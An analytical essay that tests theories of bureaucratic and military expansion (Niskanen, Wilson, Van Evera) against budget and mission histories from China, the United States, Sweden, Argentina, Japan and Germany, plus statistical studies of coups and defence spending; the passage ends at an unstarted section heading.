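China's published defence budget was 104.65 billion yuan in 1999. For 2026 it is about 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion), 7 percent more than the year before, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*. The budget has risen eighteenfold since 1999, far more than prices in China. If the PLA still has about 2 million members, the budget per member has risen from roughly 42,000 yuan to 955,000. Published budgets omit a good deal of spending, including some weapons research. Wang calculated that real military spending in the 1990s was 1.7 to 1.8 times the official figure.

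The cuts of the 1980s, unlike the later ones, resemble what happened to the American army after 1945, because the PLA lost both soldiers and money. Between 1989 and 1998, by Wang's estimate, its real spending rose by 73 percent, although it fell for three years in the middle of the decade. The cuts of 1997, 2003 and 2015 therefore came while the PLA was growing richer.

An army can pay for growth by cutting soldiers. Suppose an army has a budget of 100 and spends 60 on soldiers and 40 on weapons and training. If it dismisses a fifth of its soldiers and keeps the same budget, it spends 48 on those who remain and has 52 for weapons and training, 30 percent more than before. The army has shrunk if measured by its number of soldiers, but a neighbouring country might consider it more dangerous.

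A theory of military expansion must therefore specify which kind it predicts, because personnel, budget, missions and autonomy can move in different directions, as they did in China. The PLA has less than half the personnel it had in 1985, but its budget has multiplied and its missions have grown. A 2015 government paper assigned it to protect sea lanes and Chinese interests overseas, and *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) describes the party as increasingly using it along China's borders and coasts.

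The PLA's autonomy has declined. It lost most of its independent income in 1998, and civilian investigators could pursue corruption in its ranks for the first time, which angered many officers. The party has continued to remove senior commanders, including the top general Zhang Youxia in January 2026 (Malay Mail, 2026).

These changes fit Niskanen's theory fairly well, because he expected officials to maximize their budget, not their staff. They fit Posen's theory less well, because he expected armed forces to seek size and autonomy as well as wealth. But the party decided all four outcomes, so they are more direct evidence of what the party wanted than of what the officers wanted.

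### Acceptance or bargain

Mulvenon's interviews in Beijing suggest that the PLA's leaders sincerely wanted to give up the businesses. They were tired of corruption, which two of their most senior colleagues had publicly criticized in 1993, and wanted an army that prepared for war. The PLA had reportedly drawn up its own plan for leaving business at least six months before Jiang's speech. Its leaders had similar reasons to accept a smaller force. Blasko writes that they and Jiang settled on a PLA that would be smaller, better equipped and more focused on the sea after seeing American technology in the 1991 Gulf War and facing a crisis over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996.

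The case for a bargain also rests on evidence from Mulvenon, who uses the term "conditional compliance" for a military that obeys its civilian leaders as long as they meet certain conditions, in this case adequate compensation. The complaints about the 1999 budget were strong enough to reach the official media. Officers would have had less reason to feel cheated if they had simply wanted to get rid of the businesses.

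Officers objected openly to the size of the payment and to the corruption investigations, but the army's leaders seem to have raised little objection to leaving business itself. Fear may explain part of this, since haggling over money was safer than opposing an order that Jiang had announced on national television, but it cannot fully explain it, because officers were willing to complain about other things.

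The two views are compatible. A general who cares mainly about being ready for war has good reason to give up hotels and surplus infantry, and equally good reason to demand money for missiles. The views differ over whether the PLA would have obeyed without being paid. The closest thing to a test came in the spring of 1999, when the handover continued even though the compensation had turned out far smaller than officers expected. But the budget improved within a few months, and officers who resisted risked arrest.

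The ground force's losses are harder to explain as a bargain. Its officers dominated the PLA's central departments, which also served as the ground force's headquarters, yet it took most of the troop cuts while the other services had priority for new money. If these officers had a strong drive for size, or even the attachment to existing missions that Van Evera describes, they should have resisted stubbornly, and they were in the best position to do so. They may have accepted that land war mattered less, or the party may have overruled them. The PLA publishes neither its chiefs' budget requests nor the plans they rejected, so outsiders cannot tell which.

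## Turning down missions and weapons: American drug patrols and the Swedish atomic bomb

Officers who lose soldiers to a budget cut need not say what they think of it, but those who turn down a mission usually have to explain why, often to politicians who want them to accept it. During the 1980s the leaders of the American armed forces resisted joining the war on drugs, though Congress was eager to involve them. In Sweden the Supreme Commander, who commanded all three services, campaigned for atomic weapons in the 1950s, but the services lost interest in the 1960s. New missions and weapons normally bring money and posts, so both episodes look like evidence against an organizational drive to expand.

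### Wilson on autonomy

The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained such refusals without assuming that officials are modest. He advised an FBI director in the 1970s and wrote a book about the bureau and the federal narcotics agents. The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co* quotes the book's central claim, that the dominant motive of public executives is "the desire for autonomy, and not for large budgets". In a later book, *Bureaucracy*, he added that an autonomous agency has few or no rivals in its field, as well as freedom from outside control.

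Growth can reduce autonomy in this sense. Ellison (1995) points out in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy* that an agency with new responsibilities also has new committees and interest groups to answer to. The signs he lists of an agency defending its autonomy include evading control by elected officials, fending off other agencies, and avoiding unwanted functions. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement because undercover agents would have had to mix with criminals, which risked corruption and scandal.

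The Department of Agriculture tried for years to hand the food stamp programme to the department responsible for welfare. Food stamps made up two-thirds of Agriculture's budget, according to davekasten, a policy consultant who reviewed Wilson's *Bureaucracy*. The budget-maximizing agency head in Niskanen's model would never try to give that away. The review also mentions Wilson's examples of military services that accepted lower budgets in exchange for less Pentagon oversight.

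Wilson's argument is loose, and he doubted that anyone would ever produce a real theory of organizations. An agency that refuses a task may be protecting its autonomy, but one that accepts the same task may be keeping out a rival, so the argument predicts something only if one can say beforehand which tasks an agency will dislike. Wilson's examples suggest that these are tasks unlike its existing work, especially when other agencies already do them or failure would be public. Drug interdiction, or stopping drugs on their way into the country, fits that description closely.

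### The Pentagon's objections

The US Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 outlaws using the Army or Air Force to execute the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it (Doyle 2000, *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*). In 1981 Congress let the armed forces give civilian police more help, such as equipment and training, but required the Pentagon to write rules keeping its personnel out of searches, seizures and arrests.

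The Pentagon was willing to help on those terms. In fiscal 1987 it lent police agencies aircraft and equipment worth $303 million, and Navy ships in the Caribbean carried Coast Guard teams who made the arrests. But the Pentagon's leaders objected to doing more. When conservative Republicans proposed using troops against smugglers on the southern border, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger called the idea "absurd", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Urban Blood Baths Spur Plan for Pentagon War on Drugs*. The Secretary of the Navy called it "childish".

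The House of Representatives disagreed, and in September 1986, two months before an election, it voted to order the military to seal the borders against drugs. The Los Angeles Times' *The House* reported that liberal critics thought it dangerous to involve soldiers in law enforcement, while conservative critics thought the Pentagon had enough to do. The House also passed another amendment to the same bill by 359 to 52, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. That amendment would have let the Secretary of Defense assign troops to help with searches and arrests outside American land territory. The order to seal the borders did not become law.

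In May of 1988, another election year, the House tried again, passing a similar order 385 to 23. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Use Military in Fight on Drugs* (1988) reports that the order gave President Reagan 45 days to "substantially halt" smuggling by air and sea.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress that carrying out the order would require 90 infantry battalions, about half the active force, and 1,000 of the Air Force's 2,600 fighters. They would also need 54,000 more soldiers, twice as many Army helicopter companies and three times as many AWACS radar planes as existed, and about 50 more cruisers and destroyers than the Navy had at sea. Duncan Hunter, the congressman who had proposed the order, accused them of exaggerating.

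This estimate is hard to explain by a simple drive for size. Congress was demanding a result, voters were afraid of drugs, and the chiefs had a list of the extra ships, aircraft and soldiers they would need. Niskanen expected officials to use such a "requirement" to ask for money, but the chiefs used it to argue that the mission was impossible. They may have doubted that Congress would ever pay for the whole list, in which case accepting the mission would have meant taking most of the forces from their existing work.

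Officers gave other reasons too. Air Force officers worried that pilots would have only seconds to decide what to do about a civilian plane that ignored an order to land. One Army officer asked whether the drug war could be won, and military officials feared that the public would blame them for losing it. Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, argued at hearings in June 1988 that military equipment was designed for war, that regularly diverting it would damage readiness, and that no interdiction programme would work while Americans wanted drugs so much. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs called it a myth that more interdiction would significantly reduce drug use.

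Fear of blame is the kind of motive Wilson describes, but the officers were also largely right that the task would fail. Five years later, a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the flow of cocaine had not appreciably declined. It was subtitled "Heavy Investment in Military Surveillance Is Not Paying Off". A refusal based on a sound forecast of failure is weak evidence of whether an organization wants to grow.

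### A smaller mission than Congress wanted

Carlucci took part in two days of negotiations before the Senate passed its own version by 83 to 6. That version gave the Navy power to make arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs Drug Role for Military*. *Increased DoD Role in Drug Interdiction* (1988), an internal CIA memo, adds that the Senate wanted the President to name a lead agency and merely recommended the Defense Department.

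The final law, passed in September 1988, made the Defense Department the single lead agency for detecting and monitoring drug shipments by air and sea, and generally left searches and arrests to others. The Pentagon was given a mission it had tried to avoid, but without most of the police work. Congress set aside $300 million for the first year, about a tenth of 1 percent of the defence budget. GAO reported that $200 million of this went to detection and monitoring, and that the money did not become available until April 1989, more than six months into the fiscal year.

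The law also gave the Pentagon rivals, which Wilson says agencies try to avoid. The Customs Service and the Coast Guard already ran their own surveillance flights and patrols. In 1991, GAO's *Drug Control* found that the military had extended coverage of the smuggling routes but had been less successful at combining its operations, especially in the air, with those of the civilian agencies.

### Did commanders come to like the mission?

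Many accounts of the drug war say the military changed its mind when the Cold War ended and it needed new work. GAO's *Drug Control* (1993) reports spending and activity for the first five years that seem at first to support this.

| Fiscal year | Total funding ($ million) | Operating costs ($ million) | Flying hours | Ship days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 212 | 72 | 18,436 | 2,081 |
| 1990 | 484 | 120 | 48,026 | 3,830 |
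| 1991 | 767 | 216 | 78,168 | 5,051 |
| 1992 | 962 | 276 | 70,733 | 4,091 |
| 1993 (estimate) | 844 | 293 | 94,623 | 4,968 |

Total funding more than quadrupled in three years, while the Base Force plan was cutting the rest of the military. But the first jump came too early for the end of the Cold War to explain it. In October 1989, the month before East Germany opened the Berlin Wall, the joint task force in the main smuggling region received what one official called "a quantum increase" in ships and aircraft. The commanders were carrying out instructions from Congress, which had ordered the expansion a year earlier, and from the Secretary of Defense, who in 1989 declared the drug mission a high priority for national security.

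A second expansion, in August 1990, looks more like the military's own choice. The Defense Department began 90 days of "enhanced" operations to learn more about smuggling patterns and never returned to the earlier level. Officials said this was because they had detected more smuggling than before. GAO called the department's approach aggressive and expansionary, but added that the White House drug office had endorsed it and sometimes asked for more.

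The best evidence that the Pentagon had become attached to the mission's money comes from 1993, when GAO suggested that Congress cut at least $72 million from the cost of the patrols and take some or all of it out of the defence budget. Pentagon officials objected that all their flying hours and ship days, including those spent on drug patrols, were essential training for war, although Carlucci had warned five years earlier that diverting forces to the patrols would damage readiness. They conceded that some patrols did not provide the right training but said that readiness had not suffered much. GAO replied that if all the hours had been essential, five years of poor training would have done serious damage.

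The Pentagon thus resisted the mission when Congress first offered it and defended the money once it was part of the budget. One fairly innocent explanation is that cutting the patrols would have reduced the hours that crews spent in the air and at sea. Congress suspected something worse, and in 1991 the Senate Appropriations Committee warned that it would not let the programme "act as a funding source" for projects that the ordinary defence budget could not cover.

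The Navy's choice of aircraft gave some reason to suspect its motives. In March 1992 the Joint Staff's director for operations testified that cocaine moved north from South America mainly in small private planes. Yet more than half of the Navy's flying hours on drug patrol that year went to P-3 patrol planes without a radar for finding aircraft. The Navy had bought the P-3 mainly to hunt Soviet submarines, which were becoming less of a worry. It may have wanted to keep the crews busy, or it may just have sent the planes it had.

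Officers' statements from these years are mixed. In March 1992 the commander of the task force told senators that his forces were doing as much in a year as a fleet deployed to the Mediterranean, which he called "a substantial commitment". That month the director for operations warned that driving smugglers from planes to shipping containers would not count as success. Five years later, *Sticking With the "Drug War"* (Dietz, 1997) argued for staying in the mission, but it was a naval officer's student paper and gave only his personal views.

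The mission was also too small to replace the Soviet Union as a reason for having a large military, though it might save some squadrons and ships from the cuts after the Cold War. In 1993 all the Pentagon's drug programmes together cost $1.14 billion, less than 1 percent of the defence budget.

### The patrols after 1992

The services cut their drug patrols as budgets went on falling. If they had wanted the patrols as a substitute for their lost work, they should have protected them. GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) reports that military flight hours on the main smuggling routes fell from 46,264 in 1992 to 14,770 in 1999, a drop of 68 percent, and that ship days fell by 62 percent. From 1993 to 1999, the Pentagon's drug budget shrank by 24 percent after inflation, while its whole budget shrank by 14 percent.

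A shortage of equipment explains only part of this. The Navy had 255 P-3s in 1992 and 244 in 1999, a drop of 4 percent, but the hours they flew on drug patrol fell by 64 percent. The average per plane fell from about 91 hours to 34. When equipment was scarce, Pentagon policy ranked drug patrols fourth, after war, other operations that might meet hostile forces, and training. Commands that supplied ships and planes could ask to be excused from drug duty when something more important came up.

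Other missions often took priority over drug patrols. In 1999 the Air Force sent one of its two AWACS planes on drug duty to patrol over Iraq and then to the war in Kosovo, and by December it had not returned. Smugglers had also shifted from aircraft to boats, which justified fewer flights, though not fewer ship days. The Coast Guard and the Customs Service made up for some of the military's cuts. The military may have had good reasons for each reduction, but the low priority it gave the mission is consistent with the objections of the 1980s.

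Southern Command, the headquarters for operations in Latin America, disagreed. Its commander complained of "significant deficiencies" in the equipment available, and in 1999 the Pentagon met only 43 percent of his requests for intelligence and surveillance flights. *Cocaine Madness*, an article critical of American policy in the Andes, argues that the drug war quickly became a rationale for the command. Southern Command had few other large tasks, whereas the Navy and Air Force had to supply the ships and planes on top of many other duties.

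Commanders therefore came to support the mission more where it was central to their work, and the Pentagon defended its funding for a time. But through most of the 1990s the services devoted less and less to it. *Reluctant Recruits*, the title of Zirnite's (1997) study of the military's part in the drug war, still described the services fairly well.

### The Swedish campaign for the bomb

Sweden's armed forces at first asked for the atomic bomb. Within weeks of Hiroshima, the Supreme Commander requested a report on the new weapon from the country's defence research establishment. Its scientists worked mainly on protection against nuclear attack, but they also studied how Sweden could build a bomb, with major investigations in 1948, 1953, 1955, 1957 and 1965.

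General Nils Swedlund, Supreme Commander from 1951 to 1961, publicly called for nuclear weapons in his 1954 defence plan. The head of the air force had argued for them two years earlier. Sweden was neutral, and no ally had pledged to use nuclear weapons on its behalf. An invader from across the Baltic would also have to gather ships and troops in ports and on beaches, where a few small nuclear bombs could destroy them. A theory of organizational drives would predict Swedlund's campaign, but the Soviet Union's position across the Baltic could also explain it.

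The project made substantial progress. Sweden had large deposits of uranium and designed reactors that could run on it, so that it could produce plutonium without accepting another country's conditions. According to Bergenäs, by the late 1950s Swedish planners had estimated what the plutonium and the weapons would cost, mastered the implosion method of detonating a bomb, and finished plans for deploying and using one. Cole concludes in *Atomic Bombast* that the research gave Sweden the knowledge to make sophisticated weapons even without testing them.

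Politicians stopped the project from advancing while Swedlund was still pressing for it. The Social Democrats, who led the government, were deeply divided. Their women's federation came out against the bomb in 1956, and Foreign Minister Östen Undén also opposed it. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had at first been sympathetic, feared that a decision either way would split the party. In 1958 parliament approved more research on protection but did not authorize a bomb. The government called its policy "freedom of action", which meant keeping the option open without using it. Some of the protection research was useful for designing weapons, so the compromise gave the military part of what it wanted.

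### Why the Swedish services lost interest

While the bomb was still a research project, it took few resources from the rest of the armed forces. By the early 1960s planners had to consider paying for it out of the ordinary defence budget, along with the Viggen, an expensive new combat aircraft. Officers began to doubt that the bomb was worth giving up aircraft and conventional forces. Swedlund's successor, Torsten Rapp, came from the air force, and by the middle of the decade the high command had stopped pressing for a Swedish bomb.

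Suppose a country spends 100 a year on defence, including 40 on aircraft, and a bomb programme would cost 6 a year. If parliament adds the 6 to the defence budget, no service loses money. If the budget is fixed and the air force has to pay for the programme, it loses 15 percent of its spending on aircraft. An air force general might support the programme in the first case and oppose it in the second, even if he wants his service to grow just as much in both.

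There were other possible reasons besides cost. By the 1960s the public had turned against the bomb and the government was clearly reluctant to build it, so a chief who still wanted one had little to gain by asking. Some officers may also have decided that the bomb would make Sweden less safe by making it a likelier target for nuclear attack. Cole takes this kind of reasoning seriously in *Sweden Without the Bomb*. He describes how a group of defence specialists thought the problem through, and he suggests that the best way to keep other countries from acquiring the bomb may be to make them better nuclear strategists.

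According to the same study, Swedish leaders assumed, by what Cole calls "a most astonishing logic", that the American nuclear guarantee to NATO somehow also covered Sweden, which was not a member. If officers shared that assumption, they could do without a national bomb, much as Japanese governments could keep their forces small under American protection.

The United States also worked against the bomb more directly. It sold reactor technology and fuel only for civilian use, and in 1960 its National Security Council decided not to help Sweden acquire nuclear weapons. American reactors were a cheaper way to generate electricity than the Swedish design, which was meant to serve both civilian and military needs. Keeping a military option became harder as Sweden relied more on American technology.

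Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968 and promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019, Physics Today) notes that the country had by then worked for more than 20 years on a programme capable of producing its own arsenal. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945–1968* judges that Sweden could have had nuclear weapons within a few years. Its abstract attributes the decision not to acquire them to public opposition, American policy, stronger international norms against proliferation, and the conflict between civilian and military nuclear aims.

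That list does not include military doubts, and the order of events suggests they were not essential. Civilians held the bomb back in 1958 against the Supreme Commander's advice, and they could probably have done so again ten years later. The doubts made the decision easier, because the government could sign the treaty without first defeating a campaign by its own generals. But nobody ever offered the Swedish services a bomb with the money to pay for it, so their loss of interest is a weaker kind of refusal than the Pentagon's.

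### What a refusal is evidence of

The value of a refusal as evidence about an organizational drive depends largely on what came with the offer. If a service turns down a weapon because it would have to give up aircraft, it has shown only that it prefers the aircraft. But it gives up a chance to grow when it turns down a task that comes with enough new money and people to do it. The food stamp programme comes close to the second case, because the Department of Agriculture would have lost the programme's large budget along with it. The drug mission falls somewhere in between, because it came with some money but far less than the Joint Chiefs said they would need to do what the House demanded.

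Some refusals also protect the organization's reputation, which helps it get money later. If the generals had promised to stop the drug trade and failed, Congress might have trusted them less the next time they asked for tanks. A chief can therefore turn down a small gain now for the sake of larger ones later. This motive would be hard to distinguish from the desire for autonomy that Wilson describes, since both would lead him to avoid a public failure that would invite outside control.

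An organization's other requests help narrow down why it refused a mission or weapon. A force that had no wish to grow would turn down additions even to its favourite work. Weinberger, who called the border mission absurd, was one of the most determined advocates of higher military spending in Reagan's cabinet, and he presided over most of a build-up that raised the defence budget by roughly half in real terms in the first half of the 1980s. The Swedish air force lost interest in the bomb while it was trying to pay for the Viggen. Both militaries were selective about how they grew, as Van Evera would expect of organizations that put their essence before their size.

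## What militaries did when restraint was lifted

The armed forces in the earlier cases all answered to civilians who could overrule them, so their behaviour cannot show what they would have done unrestrained. Other militaries have been much freer, either because officers seized the government or because the law put them beyond civilian control. If armed forces in general want to grow, all of these should have grown more than other forces facing similar dangers, whereas if that desire depends on circumstances, only some should have.

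### Wars under military rule

Many scholars believe that officers are more cautious than civilians about starting wars because they know what combat is like. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) tested this against the possibility that civilian oversight makes them cautious. An officer whose president can punish him for a botched operation has reason to be careful, whatever he has learned in battle. If combat experience were enough to make officers cautious, they would remain so when they were in charge.

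In Sechser's statistical comparison, however, states with strong civilian control were on average less likely to initiate military action than states without it. Sechser concludes that military leaders are much more aggressive than civilian ones. Sekeris (2010) similarly found that, from 1975 to 2001, international conflict was more likely in countries whose head of state or defence minister was a military officer.

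Military governments may also arise in more dangerous places. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, argues that a country with a disputed border builds a large army, which can then take over the government, and that the same dispute makes fighting likelier. Kim found some evidence that military dictatorships started more disputes than civilian ones, but the difference disappeared once he took account of territorial rivalries with neighbours. When he also allowed for unmeasured differences between pairs of countries, civilian dictatorships looked more warlike, if anything. Kim's result makes it harder to attribute military governments' disputes to the soldiers running them, though it doesn't directly refute Sechser's, because Sechser's comparison was with states under civilian control and Kim's was with other dictatorships.

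Even if Sechser is right, a readiness to fight is only indirect evidence of a wish to grow. A military ruler may start a war for reasons that come from his own position and have little to do with his army's size. Kim describes one theory in which such rulers use conflict to rally support because they lack a political party to keep them in power, and another in which they make fewer concessions to other states because they expect prison or death if they lose office. Budgets are more direct evidence of what Niskanen and Van Evera predict.

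### Defence budgets after coups

A coup is a fairly good test of the theory because it can remove civilian control within a day. Bove and Nisticò (2014), in *Coups d'état and Defense Spending*, studied 20 successful and 20 failed coups, using data for 1960 to 2007. For each country, they combined countries without coups into a weighted average that had similar defence spending, income, population and other characteristics over the ten years before the coup. They then compared defence spending as a share of national output in the country and in this average over the next seven years.

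Chile's twin was made up of 28 percent Canada, 23 percent Malaysia, 22 percent Sri Lanka and 16 percent Spain, with small parts of three other countries. Before General Augusto Pinochet's coup in 1973, Chile and the twin both spent an average of 2.07 percent of output on defence. Seven years after the coup, Chile's defence spending as a share of output was 2.8 percentage points higher than the twin's.

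Average spending over the period was higher than the twin's after 11 of the successful coups and lower after nine. The table gives some of the larger changes and two cases in which generals took power and spending fell.

| Coup | Who governed afterwards | Average difference (points of output) | Difference in year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1976 | Military junta until 1983 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Chile, 1973 | Military junta under Pinochet | +1.7 | +2.8 |
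| Liberia, 1980 | Samuel Doe, a master sergeant | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Pakistan, 1999 | General Pervez Musharraf | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Turkey, 1980 | Generals until 1983 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Portugal, 1974 | Officers, then elected governments | −2.9 | −5.0 |

Bove and Nisticò conclude that successful coups tend to raise military spending considerably, and that where spending fell, the coup had often led to democracy. Portugal fits this well, since the officers who overthrew its dictatorship also ended its colonial wars in Africa, which had accounted for a large part of its military spending. But the general conclusion is somewhat stronger than the figures support. The average rise across all 20 successful coups is only about 0.25 points, no more than after the 20 failed ones. Successful coups changed spending by about twice as much as failed ones, but some raised it and others cut it.

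Pakistan is the case that a general drive to grow explains least well. Musharraf, the head of the army, stayed in power throughout the seven years, and defence took a smaller share of output than in the twin in every one of them. The Turkish generals, who ruled until elections in late 1983, kept spending within 0.2 points of the twin's in each year of their rule, and the large falls came afterwards. Perhaps the coups changed little, because both armies had been powerful for decades and may already have had about as much money as they wanted. A defence budget can also grow while its share of output falls, if the economy grows faster. Still, neither army used its control of the government to take a larger share.

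In *Loyalty for Sale?*, Leon finds that successful coups raise military spending by more than failed ones. This comparison is useful because in both groups someone in the army wanted power enough to attempt a coup, and the outcome may depend on luck. Leon also finds that coups are more likely when military spending is a relatively low share of output, and suggests that soldiers may seize power partly to get more money.

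### Spending under military governments

Bove and Brauner (2014), in *The demand for military expenditure in authoritarian regimes*, compared 64 dictatorships from 1960 to 2000. They distinguished military regimes, run by a group of officers, from party regimes and from personalist regimes, in which one man decides nearly everything. Comparing each country with itself over time and controlling for wars, income and population, they found that military regimes spent nearly twice as large a share of output on defence as personalist regimes, and a share about 70 percent larger than party regimes.

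The result depends on that method. When Bove and Brauner compared all the countries directly, military regimes spent only about 7 percent more than personalist ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and party regimes appeared to spend the most. The first method is better at excluding fixed differences between countries, such as geography, but it relies on countries that changed from one kind of dictatorship to another. Bove and Brauner do not claim that military rule causes the higher spending.

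Officers can also gain influence without a dictatorship. Bove and Nisticò, in *Military in Politics and Budgetary Allocations*, found that the more the military takes part in making policy, the more likely it is to obtain a larger share of economic output. They tried to rule out the reverse explanation, that well-funded armies gain influence, by using other variables to isolate the effect of military involvement.

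Officers in government may spend more on the military because they want a stronger army, or because they are afraid of their colleagues. A general who took power in a coup knows how coups work and has good reason to keep the other generals content. In that case, the higher budget is evidence of what the other officers want, or of what the ruler thinks they want. They may want pay and comfort for themselves, which would not be evidence of an organizational drive, just as the smuggling profits of Chinese officers were not.

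Civilian governments face the same problem. In *Grand Extortion*, Collier and Hoeffler (2006) observe that a larger army contains more officers who might attempt a coup, so a government with nothing else to consider should cut the army when the risk of a coup rises. But officers can also threaten a coup unless the government pays them more. They risk a purge if they do, so the threat is worth making only where coups are already fairly likely. In a worldwide sample, Collier and Hoeffler found that governments responded to a rising risk by cutting military spending if the yearly risk was below about 9 percent, and by increasing spending if it was above that level. The risk in an average country was 1.6 percent, so extortion on this scale was the exception.

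It was more common in Africa. Using records of 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots, Collier and Hoeffler found that African governments raised military spending as the danger of a coup grew, and that the spending made successful coups less likely. But rulers may have spent more for other reasons, such as creating a presidential guard to watch the army. *Coup Traps*, a preliminary draft by the same economists (Collier and Hoeffler 2005), also used the same records and found that high military spending might even raise the risk. The later paper is more credible because it tried to separate the effect of spending on coups from the effect of coups on spending, but its finding deserves some caution because the result changed with the method.

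Worldwide, governments at higher risk of a coup kept fewer soldiers for a given budget, which left more money per soldier for pay or equipment. These governments, at least, did not expect to win their officers' loyalty by enlarging the army.

### Argentina under and after the junta

Argentina's armed forces have been unusually free of restraint and unusually weak within one generation. The three service commanders who overthrew President Isabel Perón in March 1976 closed Congress, replaced the Supreme Court and divided much of the government among the army, navy and air force, whose officers ran provinces, ministries and state companies. The forces also abducted and killed thousands of people, mostly in secret, in what they called a war against subversion.

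In Bove and Nisticò's comparison, Argentina's defence spending was level with its twin's in 1976, 1.5 percentage points of GDP higher in 1978 and 3.3 points higher in 1982. The theory of bureaucracy would predict this increase when officers set their own budget, but Argentina also nearly went to war with Chile in December 1978 over islands in the Beagle Channel. Pinochet's government was arming too, so the dispute may explain some of the increase in both countries. The figures are rough because they depend on converting Argentine prices into dollars during years of very high inflation.

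In April 1982 the junta invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims, and its forces there surrendered in June. The difference from the twin fell to 0.7 points in 1983, while the military was still in office. Raúl Alfonsín won the election that October. He cut the military budget and the number of conscripts, put civilians in charge of the Defence Ministry, and had the junta's members tried for murder and torture. In 1985 a court sentenced two of them to life in prison.

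Officers resisted, but mostly over the trials. At Easter 1987 Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico and other officers occupied an army school near Buenos Aires, demanding an end to the prosecutions and the removal of the army's chief of staff. The chief soon left, and within two months Congress passed a law that protected most junior officers from trial. Rico led another mutiny in January 1988, and Colonel Mohamed Alí Seineldín led a third that December. By then the rebels also wanted better pay, more money for the army and public recognition of its campaign against subversion. Seineldín's followers rebelled for the last time in December 1990, under President Carlos Menem, and loyal troops defeated them in a day of fighting.

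The mutineers' main demands, immunity from civilian courts and a say in who led the army, were about autonomy. Money came second, and none of the mutinies aimed to restore the army of 1982 or add divisions. This order fits Van Evera's view that officers defend what they have before they try to enlarge it, but officers facing prison would have put ending the trials first whatever else they wanted.

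Menem pardoned the convicted commanders but kept shrinking the forces. He ended conscription in 1994, after the killing of a conscript in his barracks caused a public outcry. The forces had about 150,000 members in the early 1980s and roughly half as many by the late 1990s. In the 2010s Argentina spent less than 1 percent of its GDP on defence. Officers complained about worn-out equipment but did not revolt.

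Argentine officers had little hope of getting more and a good deal to lose by demanding it, so their silence is weak evidence that they were content. Argentina also faced fewer threats, having settled its main disputes with Chile and ended its nuclear rivalry with Brazil. A somewhat better test came in December 2001, when the economy collapsed, police killed protesters, and five men held the presidency in under two weeks. The army did not take power, though earlier Argentine armies had done so in less serious crises. The public would probably have resisted a coup, so fear may explain this too, but it is at least some evidence that the officers no longer wanted to govern.

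### Imperial Japan and Wilhelmine Germany

Japan's officers could escape civilian control without a coup. In 1878 the government created an army general staff on the Prussian model, answerable to the emperor rather than the cabinet. The constitution of 1889 made the emperor supreme commander, and the chiefs of staff could report to him on operations without first consulting the prime minister. In practice the emperor seldom overruled them.

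The army could also bring down a cabinet. From 1900 the war minister had to be a serving general and the navy minister a serving admiral. If the army disliked a government, its minister could resign and the generals could refuse to supply another, and no cabinet could continue without a war minister. The government relaxed the rule in 1913 to admit retired officers, but the army had it restored in 1936.

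In 1912 the army used this power to try to grow, as Niskanen would predict. It wanted two new divisions for Korea, which Japan had annexed. The cabinet refused because it was trying to save money. The war minister then resigned, the army would not name a successor, and the government fell. The army got its divisions three years later.

But the Japanese army did not always expand. Parliament still had to approve budget increases, and in the 1920s the political parties were strong and the public was tired of military spending. The army dismissed about 60,000 men from 1922. In 1925 General Kazushige Ugaki, the war minister, abolished four of its 21 divisions and spent much of the savings on aircraft, tanks and other modern equipment. The army still had direct access to the emperor, so legal independence alone was not enough to produce growth.

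The political restraints on Japan's military gave way in the 1930s, partly because officers attacked them. In September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria blew up a section of railway, blamed the Chinese and occupied the region, and the cabinet failed to stop them. Naval officers murdered the prime minister in 1932. In February 1936, junior army officers led some 1,400 soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several leading politicians, including the finance minister, Korekiyo Takahashi, who had been trying to hold down military budgets. The armed forces took about 30 percent of central government spending in 1931 and nearly half in 1936, before the full-scale war with China began. The army grew from 17 divisions at the start of 1937 to 51 at the end of 1941. Spending on its postwar successors, which were under civilian officials and a ban on sending troops abroad, stayed near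 1 percent of national product.

This is probably the sharpest contrast within any one country, but the expansion had other causes besides the army's budget. Many officers believed that Japan needed Manchuria's coal and iron for a long war against the Soviet Union, which was building up its forces in the Far East. Some of the killers of 1936 were more interested in a spiritual revolution than in gaining more divisions for the army. The rivalry between the services is better evidence of an organizational drive. Van Evera notes that the army wanted to confront the Soviet Union in the north, while the navy favoured an advance to the south that risked war with the United States. Each service preferred the enemy that justified its own budget. In 1934 Admiral Nobumasa Suetsugu said that even war with America was acceptable "if it will get us a budget".

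Van Evera's other full-blown case of militarism is Germany under Wilhelm II, who reigned from 1888 to 1918. He lists Argentina, Chile and Pakistan only as possible milder cases. In Germany too, the head of the general staff reported directly to the monarch, and the services pursued separate policies. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz obtained enormous sums for a battle fleet that he claimed would keep Britain out of a European war. General Alfred von Schlieffen, who drew up the army's plan for such a war, made no plans to use the fleet.

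German officers pressed for war in 1905, 1909, 1912 and 1914, and Japanese officers did so repeatedly between 1894 and 1941. Van Evera argues that they did so because both militaries exaggerated foreign dangers to win support at home and eventually came to believe their own arguments. If so, an army with unrestrained influence can acquire aims that its officers did not start with.

The German army, one of Van Evera's two extreme cases, also provides an exception to the rule that armies seek to grow. In the winter of 1912–13 Erich Ludendorff, then a colonel on the general staff, called for three new army corps to carry out the war plan. The war minister, General Josias von Heeringen, refused in order to preserve the army's aristocratic character. So large an expansion would have required officers from social classes he thought unsuitable, and he feared it would expose the army to democratic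 ideas. The army still received its largest peacetime increase that year, but without the three corps.

### Are officers who take power typical?

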